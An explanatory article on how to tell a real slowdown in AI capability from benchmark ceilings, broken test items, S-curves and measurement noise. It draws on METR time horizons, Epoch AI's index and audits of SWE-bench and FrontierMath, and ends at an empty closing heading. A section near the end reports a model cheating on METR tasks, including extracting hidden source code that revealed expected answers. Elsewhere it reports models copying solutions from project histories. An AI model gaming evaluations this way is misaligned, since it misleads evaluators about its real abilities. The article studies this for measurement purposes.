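# Telling a real AI plateau from benchmark ceilings, S-curves and noise

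## What a plateau would be and how AI progress is measured

A plateau in artificial intelligence (AI) is a lasting fall in the rate of capability growth to near zero, on a stated measure. A slowdown is a lasting fall that leaves the rate above zero. Capability means what a system can do when given a task. Researchers estimate it mostly from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. People have worried about an AI "wall" or "winter" since the present boom began around the end of 2022, as Landymore recounts in *Experts Concerned That AI Progress Could Be Speeding Toward a Sudden Wall*, and the worry tends to return when a new model disappoints users.

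### Two statements from November 2026

On 10 November 2026 the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford project in which an expert panel assesses the field every five years, published its third report. The Next Web, a technology news site, covered it under the headline "Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road". Ten days later METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an account in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's earlier chart showed the length of task that leading models can complete doubling every four months, and that some capabilities are still growing exponentially.

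The AI100 panel's wording is narrower than the headline, which makes it seem that one of the two groups must be wrong. The panel uses "scaling" to mean building AI systems with ever more compute (computing power) and data. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists the panel's twelve takeaways. The first is that "the scaling paradigm is running into data and compute constraints", with the frontier shifting toward reasoning and inference-time compute, the computation a model uses while it answers. *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the panel expects smarter algorithms and smaller models to matter more in the next phase.

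That claim is about inputs and one recipe for turning them into better models, not the rate of capability growth. The panel does address the rate in its twelfth takeaway, where it calls the pace of the past five years unprecedented and expects as many surprises in the next five if that pace continues. METR measured an output rather than inputs. Its measurement is compatible with the claim about inputs if developers have found other ways to achieve the same gains, or, for a while, if the scarcer inputs will slow the output later.

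### Measure, period and comparison rate

A third statement shows why the measure matters. The *2026 AI Index Report* (2026), from Stanford HAI, the institute that also runs AI100, says that "AI capability is not plateauing". Part of its evidence is SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix real bugs in open-source software. Scores on it rose from 60% to near 100% in a single year. This is a useful kind of claim because it names a measure and a period, so anyone can check it. But the test can't show a similar gain the following year, however much the models improve, because scores near 100% have almost no room to rise. The report's chapter on technical performance acknowledges that progress is outrunning the evaluations meant to measure it.

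Measures of AI progress can also disagree at the same moment. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four capability metrics and no sign of it on the fourth.

Whether AI progress has slowed depends as much on the comparison rate as on the measure. Suppose the length of task models can complete has been doubling every four months, a factor of 8 a year, and the doubling time then lengthens to seven months, a factor of about 3.3 a year. That is a large slowdown from the recent rate, but it matches the long-run rate, since METR's researchers first reported a doubling time of roughly seven months for 2019 to 2025. A plateau would be a much larger drop. If the doubling time went from four months to four years, growth would fall from three doublings a year to a quarter of one, or about 19% a year, which most people would call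 near zero by comparison.

A definition of a plateau also has to specify how long "lasting" is. If new records arrive every four months on average, three months without one is normal under steady progress and isn't evidence of a plateau. If a claim that AI has stalled doesn't specify a period, no later record can disprove it, because whoever made it can always say that the stall came before that record or will come after it.

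### Two ways to be wrong

Observers can report a plateau that doesn't exist or miss a real one. The reception of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, looks like a case of the first error. Landymore describes a disappointing launch, with marginal benchmark gains over the previous model, that revived talk that AI progress had hit a wall. Google's Gemini 3 models quietened some of that talk in November. Epoch AI later found that progress had accelerated on three metrics, so those metrics had not plateaued.

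The second error happens when scores keep rising while the progress people care about has slowed. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmark trends greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that AI can complete.

A government that wrongly believes AI has plateaued will prepare for weaker systems than the ones that arrive. Missing a real plateau is also risky. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, told The Guardian that many people now investing trillions expect advances to continue at about the current pace, and that hitting a wall could bring a financial crash, though he called a stall unlikely. With the same data, nobody can reduce both risks at once. Declaring a plateau after every quiet quarter will raise many false alarms, while waiting for three flat years could mean recognizing a real plateau up to three years late.

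### Exponential growth, logarithmic scales and sigmoids

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal period. If it starts at 10 and doubles every four months, it reaches 20 after four months, 40 after eight and 80 after a year. The absolute gains grow (10, 20, 40) while the growth rate stays constant at one doubling every four months, so a steady rate and growing gains can both describe the same series.

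On a logarithmic scale, equal factors cover equal distances, so the step from 10 to 20 is as tall as the step from 40 to 80. Exponential growth appears as a straight line whose slope is the growth rate. If the doubling time lengthens from four months to eight, the slope halves but the line keeps climbing, while in a plateau the line becomes nearly level.

A sigmoid, or S-curve, starts like an exponential and flattens towards an upper limit. The usual example is the logistic curve, sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), where e is about 2.718. If we scale the limit to 100 and raise x from −4 to 4 in steps of 1, the values are 1.8, 4.7, 11.9, 26.9, 50, 73.1, 88.1, 95.3 and 98.2. The first step multiplies the value by about 2.6, close to the factor of 2.7 for the exponential e^x. Absolute growth is fastest at the inflection point, which is at 50 on this curve, halfway to the limit. After that each step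 adds less, and the last adds only 2.9.

Sigmoids are used in two ways in arguments about AI progress, and the two are easy to confuse. Forecasters fit them to capability over time, with the date on the horizontal axis. People who build measures use them to relate a model's strength to its chance of passing a test item, and in that case the horizontal axis does not represent time.

### From percentage scores to latent ability

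The simplest measure is the percentage score, the share of a benchmark's items that a model gets right. It is easy to compute, but readers can easily misinterpret it because a point gained on easy items may not reflect the same improvement as a point gained on hard ones. It also doesn't measure how the model would do on a different test.

Item-response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams, deals with both problems by separating the strength of the test-taker from the difficulty of the items. It assigns each model a latent ability: a position on an unobserved scale, inferred from which items the model passes and how hard they are. In the two-parameter version that Epoch AI used to build a mathematics index,

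P(correct) = sigmoid(a × (ability − difficulty))

where a, the item's discrimination, sets how sharply the item separates stronger models from weaker ones. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. With a = 1, an advantage of one unit raises it to 73%. With a = 2 the same advantage gives 88%, and with a = 0.5 only 62%.

Abilities and difficulties can't be observed directly, so a computer searches for the values that best reproduce the record of passes and failures. This works because some models take more than one test. Suppose every item has a = 1 and an easy test has difficulty 0. Model A scores 73% on it, so its ability is 1. Model A also scores 12% on a harder test, so that test's difficulty is 3. Model B has taken only the harder test and scored 50%, so its ability is 3. Both models are now on the same scale, and the formula predicts that B would score about 95% on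 the easy test.

If a model's ability starts level with a benchmark's difficulty and rises by one unit a year, its score goes from 50% to 73%, 88%, 95% and 98% over four years. The yearly gains shrink from 23 points to 3 even though ability grows at a constant rate.

Scores on real tests need correcting before the formula fits. Guessing raises the lowest expected score above zero, and broken or impossible items keep the maximum below 100%. For one benchmark, Epoch AI subtracted the guessing rate from the raw accuracy, then divided the result by the difference between the maximum and the guessing rate. On a hypothetical test with a guessing rate of 25% and a maximum of 95%, a raw score of 60% becomes (60 − 25) / (95 − 25), or 50%.

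### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from Epoch AI, gives each AI model a single score estimated from many benchmarks. It uses the same logic, but with whole benchmarks in place of single items. Epoch AI assigns each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, and each model a capability, choosing the values that best match the published scores. Because the benchmarks have some models in common, the index can cover a longer period than any single test stays useful for.

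The index's units are set by convention. Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and all other scores are set relative to those two. Only differences on the scale are meaningful, so GPT-5 is 20 points ahead, not "15% more capable", and growth is naturally measured in points per year. The scale has no maximum, but estimating the strongest models' scores still requires test items that those models sometimes fail. Giving each model a single score also assumes that ability is roughly one thing, so a stall in one field may not show up in the index if other fields are improving quickly.

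### METR's time horizon

The time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the version that METR uses. They assembled 170 tasks, nearly all from software work, that take a person anything from a second to 30 hours. One of the shortest asks which of four files is a shell script. One of the long ones, at eight hours, asks for custom graphics-chip code that makes a financial testing tool 30 times faster. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks, and the typical time of the successful attempts (the geometric mean) became the task's length; for 21 tasks the researchers supplied estimates. Each model then tried each task about eight times, and the researchers fitted a logistic curve to its successes and failures:

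P(success) = sigmoid(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the task's length, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is close to the item-response formula. The important difference, as Kwa and colleagues point out, is that a task's difficulty comes from human working time rather than the models' results.

OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes at 50% success. Horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter. If the factor is five, a model like o3 would complete 80% of tasks that take a person 22 minutes, half of those that take 110 minutes and, since the curve is symmetric on a logarithmic scale, 20% of those that take about nine hours. A 110-minute horizon therefore does not mean that the model can work alone for 110 minutes, or that it will reliably complete shorter tasks.

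The researchers then regressed the logarithm of the horizon on the model's release date. The slope gave a doubling time of 207 days for 2019 to 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

The slope of METR's time-horizon trend is more reliable than the horizons themselves. On a small set of METR's own coding tasks, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, so the length of a horizon depends heavily on who is timed. But if every human time were five times longer, every horizon would be five times longer too, and the doubling time would not change. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, found that doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation tried, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. It also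 identifies one bias that the available data could not test. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, the error would grow with task length and change the slope, which is the measure that matters for detecting a plateau.

### The frontier series

Trend lines usually include only the frontier series, the sequence of models that each set a new best score when released. If five models come out in turn with scores of 40, 38, 47, 45 and 52, the frontier series is 40, 47, 52. METR and Epoch AI both use this series by default in their trend analyses. It keeps small, cheap models from lowering the line, but it also means the line can never fall. A day-by-day plot is flat between records even when underlying progress is steady.

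### What else can flatten a line

A flat or flattening line does not require a plateau in what AI systems can do. The other explanations are:

- The benchmark has no room left at the top.
- The test contains too few hard tasks to place the strongest models.
- The choice of axis makes steady growth look flat.
- Someone has fitted an S-curve before the data can show where it levels off.
- There are too few data points to tell a change of pace from noise.
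- No new record-setting model has come out yet, or developers are keeping their best models in-house.
- Compute or another input is growing more slowly, though each increase still buys as much capability as before.
- The people judging the models cannot see an improvement that is there.

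## Test scores near the top of a benchmark

When ability grows steadily, a percentage score rises more and more slowly as it nears 100%. At low scores, the same growth can look like an acceleration. In an idealized test, every item has a difficulty of 0 on the ability scale of item-response theory, and the best model's ability rises by one unit a year, from −4 to 4. The table gives the best model's score each year on this test and on a second test where 6% of the items are broken, so no answer to them passes.

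| Year | Ability | Score, all items sound | Score, 6% of items broken | Log-odds of the score with broken items |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −4 | 2% | 2% | −4.1 |
| 1 | −3 | 5% | 4% | −3.1 |
| 2 | −2 | 12% | 11% | −2.1 |
| 3 | −1 | 27% | 25% | −1.1 |
| 4 | 0 | 50% | 47% | −0.1 |
| 5 | 1 | 73% | 69% | 0.8 |
| 6 | 2 | 88% | 83% | 1.6 |
| 7 | 3 | 95% | 90% | 2.1 |
| 8 | 4 | 98% | 92% | 2.5 |

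Someone who checks the sound test in year 4 will have seen yearly gains of 3, 7, 15 and 23 points and would probably report that progress is accelerating. By year 8 the yearly gain has fallen back to 3 points, and the same person would report a stall.

Converting scores to log-odds removes this distortion. The log-odds of a score p are ln(p / (1 − p)), the natural logarithm of the ratio of passes to failures. On the sound test, scores of 50%, 73% and 88% have log-odds of 0, 1 and 2. The log-odds match the ability column throughout, so plotting them against time gives a straight line.

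The trend in log-odds is harder to see near the top of a benchmark because it depends on a handful of failures. On a test of 100 items, the standard error of the log-odds (the typical error from asking only that many questions) is 0.2 at a score of 50% and about 0.75 at 98%. At 98%, a full year's growth is barely larger than this error.

A straight line in log-odds also doesn't prove that ability grew in equal steps. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that modelling assumptions determine the intervals on scales like the Epoch Capabilities Index, as they do for IQ. That is a fair limit on what log-odds can show. But steady growth on one reasonable scale, as in the example, is enough to establish that a flattening percentage alone isn't evidence of a stall.

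Scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose from about 12% to 94% along an S-shaped curve, which steady improvement in AI would also produce. The blog post *Large language models are not improving exponentially* criticizes Ethan Mollick, a management professor, for drawing exponential curves through benchmark percentages, and correctly objects that such curves soon pass 100%. But it then takes the S-shape of the GPQA Diamond scores as evidence that improvement is slowing, if the scores mean what they appear to.

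The post already addresses this reply by citing GDPval, which compares AI work with that of human professionals. The latest gain on GDPval was 12 points, to 83%, the smallest so far. But the same rise in log-odds from 50% would have added about 17 points, so part of the shrinkage comes from the percentage scale.

### Items of different difficulty

Real tests mix easy and hard items, which stretches the curve. Suppose a third of the items have difficulty −3, a third 0 and a third 3. With the same growth in ability, the yearly scores are 10, 18, 29, 39, 50, 61, 71, 82 and 90%, which is nearly a straight line over eight years. Log-odds are slightly misleading here. They rise by 0.45 a year in the middle and 0.75 at the ends, so progress seems to accelerate near the top. Recovering the steady growth requires a model that includes the difficulty of each item.

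Scores can level off partway up a benchmark if it has an uneven mix of easy and hard items. If four-fifths of the items have difficulty 0 and the rest have difficulty 8, then as ability rises from 3 to 8 in steps of 1, the scores are 76, 79, 80, 82, 85 and 90%. The first four scores look like a plateau at about 80%, even though ability is rising steadily, because the models already get nearly all the easy items right and still get few of the hard ones.

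### Broken items

Some items are impossible because the question is ambiguous, the answer key is wrong or the grading program rejects correct answers. With 6% of items broken, the score in the table levels off at 94%. Log-odds then no longer help unless the analyst knows the true ceiling. Without it, they rise by about one unit a year at first but by only 0.3 in the last year, so progress appears to slow when it hasn't.

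Dividing each score by the ceiling of 0.94 before taking log-odds restores the straight line, but near the top the result is very sensitive to the ceiling estimate. An analyst who put the ceiling at 93% would find growth of 1.6 units in the last year instead of 1, so steady progress would look like an acceleration. Audits of three prominent benchmarks have shown that in practice nobody knows the ceiling to within one percentage point.

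### Audits of two coding tests

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having software engineers review 1,699 bug-fixing problems and keeping 500. Each problem comes from a real change to an open-source project, and a model solves it if its fix passes hidden tests. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the models or the dataset caused the remaining failures.

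The company audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. The most common flaw was that the hidden tests checked for details missing from the problem description. In one case, the tests required a function with a particular name, so a correct fix that used any other name failed.

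The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI picked, which a strong model often failed. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the 500. If those 82 were impossible and all the others were sound, the ceiling would be 83.6%. The rise from 74.9% to 80.9% over those six months is 0.35 units of log-odds measured against a ceiling of 100%, but 1.25 units against 83.6%, more than three times as much.

But models could score above this ceiling because they had seen some of the answers. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible, and that in one of them the model's reasoning drew on knowledge of the project's release notes. All the frontier models that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or specific wording from some of the problems. So memorization probably contributed to the scores near 100% that the *2026 AI Index Report* counts as evidence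 against a plateau. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro.

OpenAI retracted that recommendation after reviewers judged many SWE-bench Pro tasks broken. The best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of these tasks as suspect. Researchers working with AI agents reviewed the flagged tasks and judged 200 broken (27.4% of the 731), while panels of five engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%).

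Subtracting the share of broken tasks from 100% doesn't reliably give a benchmark's ceiling, because errors can raise scores as well as lower them. For SWE-bench Pro, the subtraction gives a ceiling between 66% and 73%, but models had already scored 80.3%, so they must have been passing many of the broken tasks. Some tests were too lax and let incomplete fixes through, and the engineers named this as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. The 83.6% figure for SWE-bench Verified calls for the same caution.

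### The FrontierMath audit

FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems from Epoch AI, in four tiers of difficulty. At release, Epoch AI estimated that 7% of the problems were faulty. In January 2026 it found faults in two problems in the hardest tier, according to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, and regrading old answers to one of them showed that five OpenAI model configurations had solved it. In May an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of all problems, according to a notice in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*.

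The corrected version of FrontierMath came out on 12 June 2026. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 and removed 12, leaving 338, of which 43 are in Tier 4.

These numbers cast doubt on an earlier estimate of how many FrontierMath problems models could solve. In *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025), Epoch AI ran GPT-5 32 times on the three lower tiers. It solved 29% of problems on one try and 46% at least once in 32 tries. The first doubling of tries added 5.4 points and the last only 1.5, so the share solved seemed to be levelling off below 50%. Across every run of every model, 57% of problems had been solved at least once, and Epoch AI guessed that further runs would not bring this to 70%. Allowing for up to 10% faulty problems, it concluded that the models of the time probably could not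 solve about 20%.

If a third of the problems were impossible as written, the ceiling was about 67%, and models could solve nearly all of the sound problems. That is the extreme case, because some of the review's flags were invalid and errors may have been less common in the problems that models kept failing. Still, repeated runs can't show whether a problem is too hard or has a wrong answer key, because models fail both kinds every time.

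A model's score depends on the test's setup. In the same experiment, GPT-5 scored 25% under Epoch AI's usual limit on the text a model may process and 29% with a limit ten times higher. Anyone who compared last year's model under one limit with this year's under the other would count those 4 points as a change in progress.

### The fourteen months of FrontierMath Tier 4

FrontierMath Tier 4 contains research-level problems that can take specialists weeks. The best score at its launch in July 2025 was about 5%, according to 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a Chinese technology news report. GPT-5 Pro later set a record of 13%, but its lead over the runner-up was one problem and not statistically significant, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. GPT-5.4 Pro then scored 38%.

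On the corrected version, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.0%, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 90.2% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. In September 2026 Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, after Astra solved the only problem no AI had solved.

The jump from 38% to 83% came partly from better models and partly from a better answer key. The measurement is also coarse near the top. Epoch AI keeps 41 of the 43 problems private and normally scores models on those, so a score of 97.6% means 40 out of 41 correct. One more failure would have lowered the log-odds by 0.7.

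OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to many of its problems, so prior exposure could have inflated its models' scores. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the Tier 4 problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it could not. The difference isn't statistically significant, and it is the opposite of what cheating would produce.

### How common saturation is

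In 2026 a large group of researchers compared 60 language-model benchmarks on 14 properties to learn which ones saturate. They defined saturation by how close the leading models' scores are to each other, rather than to 100%. For each benchmark, they divided the spread between the five best scores by the statistical uncertainty of a difference between two scores. Their published values for the saturation index S follow S = e^(−R²), where R is that ratio. They counted values of 0.7 or more as high.

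On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the top five scores ranged from 98.2% to 99.2%. The researchers estimated the uncertainty at 3.4 points, so the ratio of spread to uncertainty (R) is 0.30 and the saturation index (S) is 0.92. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions, the top five scores spanned 11.4 points and the index was 0.22. Nearly half of the 60 benchmarks were saturated, 14 of them with an index of at least 0.9.

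LiveBench, a regularly updated test, had an index of 0.99 although the best models scored about 79%. So a benchmark can fail to separate the leading models even when their scores are well below its ceiling, for instance because the models are similarly capable or the test is too noisy.

Of the benchmarks over five years old, 54.5% were saturated, compared with 42.9% of those under two. That difference alone was not statistically significant, but age and the number of test items were the most consistent predictors of saturation when the researchers analysed all the properties together. Benchmarks written by experts were less often saturated than others of similar age. Keeping the test questions secret made no measurable difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the study could easily have missed a real benefit.

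The study's results also depend heavily on its estimate of noise. For MATH-500, using simple sampling error would reduce the uncertainty from 3.4 points to about 0.7, and the index would fall from 0.92 to about 0.14. Because the data are a snapshot of public leaderboards, they show which properties accompany saturation but not what causes it. The study leaves the problem of distinguishing saturation from a temporary plateau to future work.

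### Harder tests and combined indices

When models saturate a benchmark, researchers usually build a harder one. Deveci and Ataman (2025), in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, attribute this cycle both to better models and to test questions that probably leaked into training data. A harder test leaves room for scores to rise, but it can be so hard that models score near zero. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, gave AI systems 68 unsolved mathematical conjectures, with a budget of $300 for each, and required proofs that a computer could check. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them, or 3%. In the same month, it scored near the top of another FrontierMath test. An observer could learn little from either score about how fast the model was improving.

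A successor benchmark also tends to measure something different. Older reasoning benchmarks combined text-only questions, easily graded answers, and tasks that human experts could do in a few hours. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls this combination obsolete and argues that new tests must give up at least one of the three features. Before joining the new test's curve to the old one, an analyst has to link the two scales using several models that took both tests and scored somewhere in the middle on each.

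Combined indices such as the ECI make those links systematically. In simulations for Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, this kind of method reliably detected, within two to three months, that the pace of progress had doubled. That is encouraging, but the simulations used synthetic data and tested a large acceleration, not a slowdown. The method also has most of the limitations of the benchmarks it combines.

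GPT-6 Astra's overall score hides differences between fields. Epoch AI's *AI in math* gives it an ECI of 166 overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. The model led the overall index and set a record in mathematics, but it was 3 points behind Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering.

### The shape of the approach to the ceiling

Another remedy is to compare the two halves of the saturating curve. If progress is steady and item difficulties are spread symmetrically around the middle, the second half mirrors the first. In the example at the start of this section, the score takes two years to go from 12% to 50% and two more to reach 88%. If the climb from 50% to 88% took four years instead, that would suggest a slowdown.

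Broken items and a cluster of very hard ones stretch the second half in the same way. One forum commenter fitted curves to four leaderboards, found that they all levelled off below 80%, and concluded that improvement was slowing, because it seemed very unlikely that more than 20% of the items were broken. The audits of SWE-bench Pro and FrontierMath have since found error rates of about 30% and 42%. The method is still worth using on thoroughly audited benchmarks, especially if several of them bend at the same date despite being at different distances from their ceilings.

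### Tests that models can nearly pass

Benchmark designers have good reason to choose tasks just beyond what the best models can do, since a test that every model passes or every model fails does little to distinguish them. But if designers keep replacing saturated tests with ones that models are about to master, some benchmark will always show steep gains, even if underlying progress has slowed.

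Suppose ability grows by one unit a year, and scores on a benchmark rise from 12% to 88% in four years. Growth then halves. On a second benchmark with the same structure, the same rise takes eight years, and the slowdown is visible. But if the second benchmark's items separate strong models from weak ones twice as sharply (a discrimination of 2 instead of 1), the rise requires only half as much growth in ability and again takes four years. Two benchmarks can therefore last equally long even if the rate of progress has halved. For the same reason, the short life of FrontierMath Tier 4 doesn't show that progress has sped up.

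The best protection is to choose tasks without looking at what models can do and keep using them for years. FrontierMath Erdős comes close, because the mathematician Bloom selected its problems for their interest and difficulty. But he chose them from conjectures that were still open in August 2026, which excluded any that AI had already settled and could make AI look weaker at open problems than it is.

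## Time-horizon estimates when the hard tasks run out

METR's time horizon has no maximum score, so it can't flatten at a ceiling as a percentage does. But METR estimates it from a fixed suite of tasks, and the longest tasks in the suite it used for most of 2026 take people about 30 hours. Once a model passes most of the long tasks, its estimated horizon depends heavily on a few results and on details of the curve fitting, so the newest point on the chart can be far above or below the true trend.

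### Why the estimate becomes unstable

A model has a two-hour horizon if its fitted success curve crosses 50% at a task length of two hours. The suite has many tasks shorter and longer than that, and the model's failures on the longer ones keep the estimate from being much higher. A model that passes nearly every long task has few such failures. Its curve crosses 50% at a length where the suite has few or no tasks, so the estimate depends on how steep the curve is.

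The ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon measures this steepness. In Kwa and colleagues' study, it was typically four to six. For Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives horizons of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%, a ratio of nearly 11. The table applies ratios of 5 and 10 to a hypothetical suite whose ten longest tasks all take 16 hours.

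| 16-hour tasks passed | 50% horizon with a gap of 5 | 50% horizon with a gap of 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 of 10 | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 6 of 10 | 26 hours | 31 hours |
| 7 of 10 | 43 hours | 65 hours |
| 8 of 10 | 80 hours | 160 hours |
| 9 of 10 | 205 hours | 615 hours |
| 10 of 10 | no upper limit | no upper limit |

With a gap of 5, the sixth success adds 10 hours to the estimate and the ninth adds 125. At nine successes, the estimates from the two gaps differ threefold, although both curves fit these ten results equally well. In a real fit, the results on shorter tasks help determine the steepness, but the analyst still has to assume that success keeps declining the same way beyond the longest tasks.

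Narrowing the estimate requires more tasks, because running each task more often adds little information. METR runs each one six times, according to its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded in every run on about a third and failed in every run on about another third. More runs of those tasks would mostly repeat the same result.

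### Wider intervals in 2026

METR calculates its 95% intervals by bootstrapping. It draws many random versions of the task set, with some tasks repeated and others left out, and fits the curve again for each version. The interval covers the middle 95% of the results. When a model has failed only a few long tasks, some versions leave out most of those failures and produce very long horizons, so the upper limit is much further from the estimate than the lower limit.

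In January 2026, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1), which enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The larger suite narrowed the interval for Opus 4.5, as the table shows. The table's last row comes from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

| Model | Suite | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Upper limit divided by estimate |
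| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | original | 289 minutes | 110 to 1,268 minutes | 4.4 |
| o3 | TH1.1 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | TH1.1 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | TH1.1 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | TH1.1 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours | 5.5 |

The improvement lasted about three weeks, until METR added Claude Opus 4.6 on 20 February. Opus 4.6's interval was wider, relative to its estimate, than Opus 4.5's had been on the old suite. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the enlarged suite as "nearly saturated".

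The first published estimate for Opus 4.6 was higher, at 14.5 hours with an upper limit of 98 hours, according to Natural 20's newsletter article *The scariest chart in AI*. On 3 March METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve's parameters from taking extreme values. By April the estimate was 12 hours, with an upper limit of 66 hours. If the correction explains the whole change, it lowered the estimate by 17% and the upper limit by a third, with no change to the model or the tasks. That would make sense if the penalty had been too strong, because a strong penalty flattens the curve, and when a model passes most of the long tasks, a flatter curve reaches 50% success at a longer task length.

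METR's staff warned against reading much into the number. Joel Becker, a researcher there, told Lee that adding or removing one task could have changed the estimate from 14.5 hours to about eight or 20 hours.

On 8 May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its time-horizon estimates and warned that its suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. It reported only a lower bound for the model, "at least 16 hours". Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* described the model as completing some tasks that take people roughly 16 hours, but a model with a much shorter horizon can also do that. Lower bounds can also create a false plateau. If the next model's result is "at least 16 hours" too and someone plots both at 16, the line will be flat however much better the second model is.

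### Runs in which the model cheated

METR (2026) ran into a different problem in June when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release. The time-horizon estimate depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating, which it defines as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

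METR can count a run in which the model cheated as a failure, leave it out, or count it as a success. Near the top of the suite, these choices give very different horizons. Suppose a model passes six of the ten 16-hour tasks honestly, passes two by cheating and fails two. If the 50% horizon is five times the 80% horizon, the 50% horizon is 26 hours when the cheated tasks count as failures, 57 hours when they are left out, and 80 hours when they count as successes.

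None of the three ways to score a run in which the model cheated is clearly right. The model might have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting the run as a failure can understate its ability. Leaving the run out assumes the cheated tasks were no harder than the rest, but a model may cheat mainly when it is stuck. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. METR also believes the wording of its prompts can affect how often models cheat, so changing the prompt between two models could look like a change in the pace of progress.

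### Horizons at 80% and 99% success

The 80% and 50% horizons come from the same curve, so one is not an independent check on the other. One of the original study's main authors explains in a note for METR that the curve has only two parameters, so better results on very long tasks can lower the 80% horizon.

Suppose a model passes 80% of 24-minute tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of ten-hour tasks, with equal numbers of each. Its 50% horizon is two hours and its 80% horizon is 24 minutes. A newer model matches it on the two shorter groups but passes 40% of the ten-hour tasks. The fitted 50% horizon rises to about 3.5 hours, while the 80% horizon falls to 16 minutes, even though the newer model is no worse at any task length.

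Something similar may have affected Opus 4.5. Its 50% time horizon set a record, but The Decoder noted that its 80% horizon was about the same as older models', so someone who followed only the 80% chart could have reported a stall.

A 99% horizon would be more useful for work in which mistakes have serious consequences, but it is nearly impossible to measure. The METR author estimates that measuring it would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths. A model whose true success rate is 99% would pass 300 tasks in a row only about 5% of the time, so a shorter run of successes is weak evidence that a model does better than 99%.

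The tasks would also need almost no label noise, meaning unfair tasks or wrong scoring. If 2% of the tasks at every length are broken, no model can pass more than 98% without cheating. The success curve then never reaches 99%, so every model's measured 99% horizon is zero. A chart of 99% horizons would stay flat until someone repaired the tasks. METR expects true horizons at high reliability to follow a similar trend to those at 50% and 80%, but that is an extrapolation.

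### The harder tasks of November 2026

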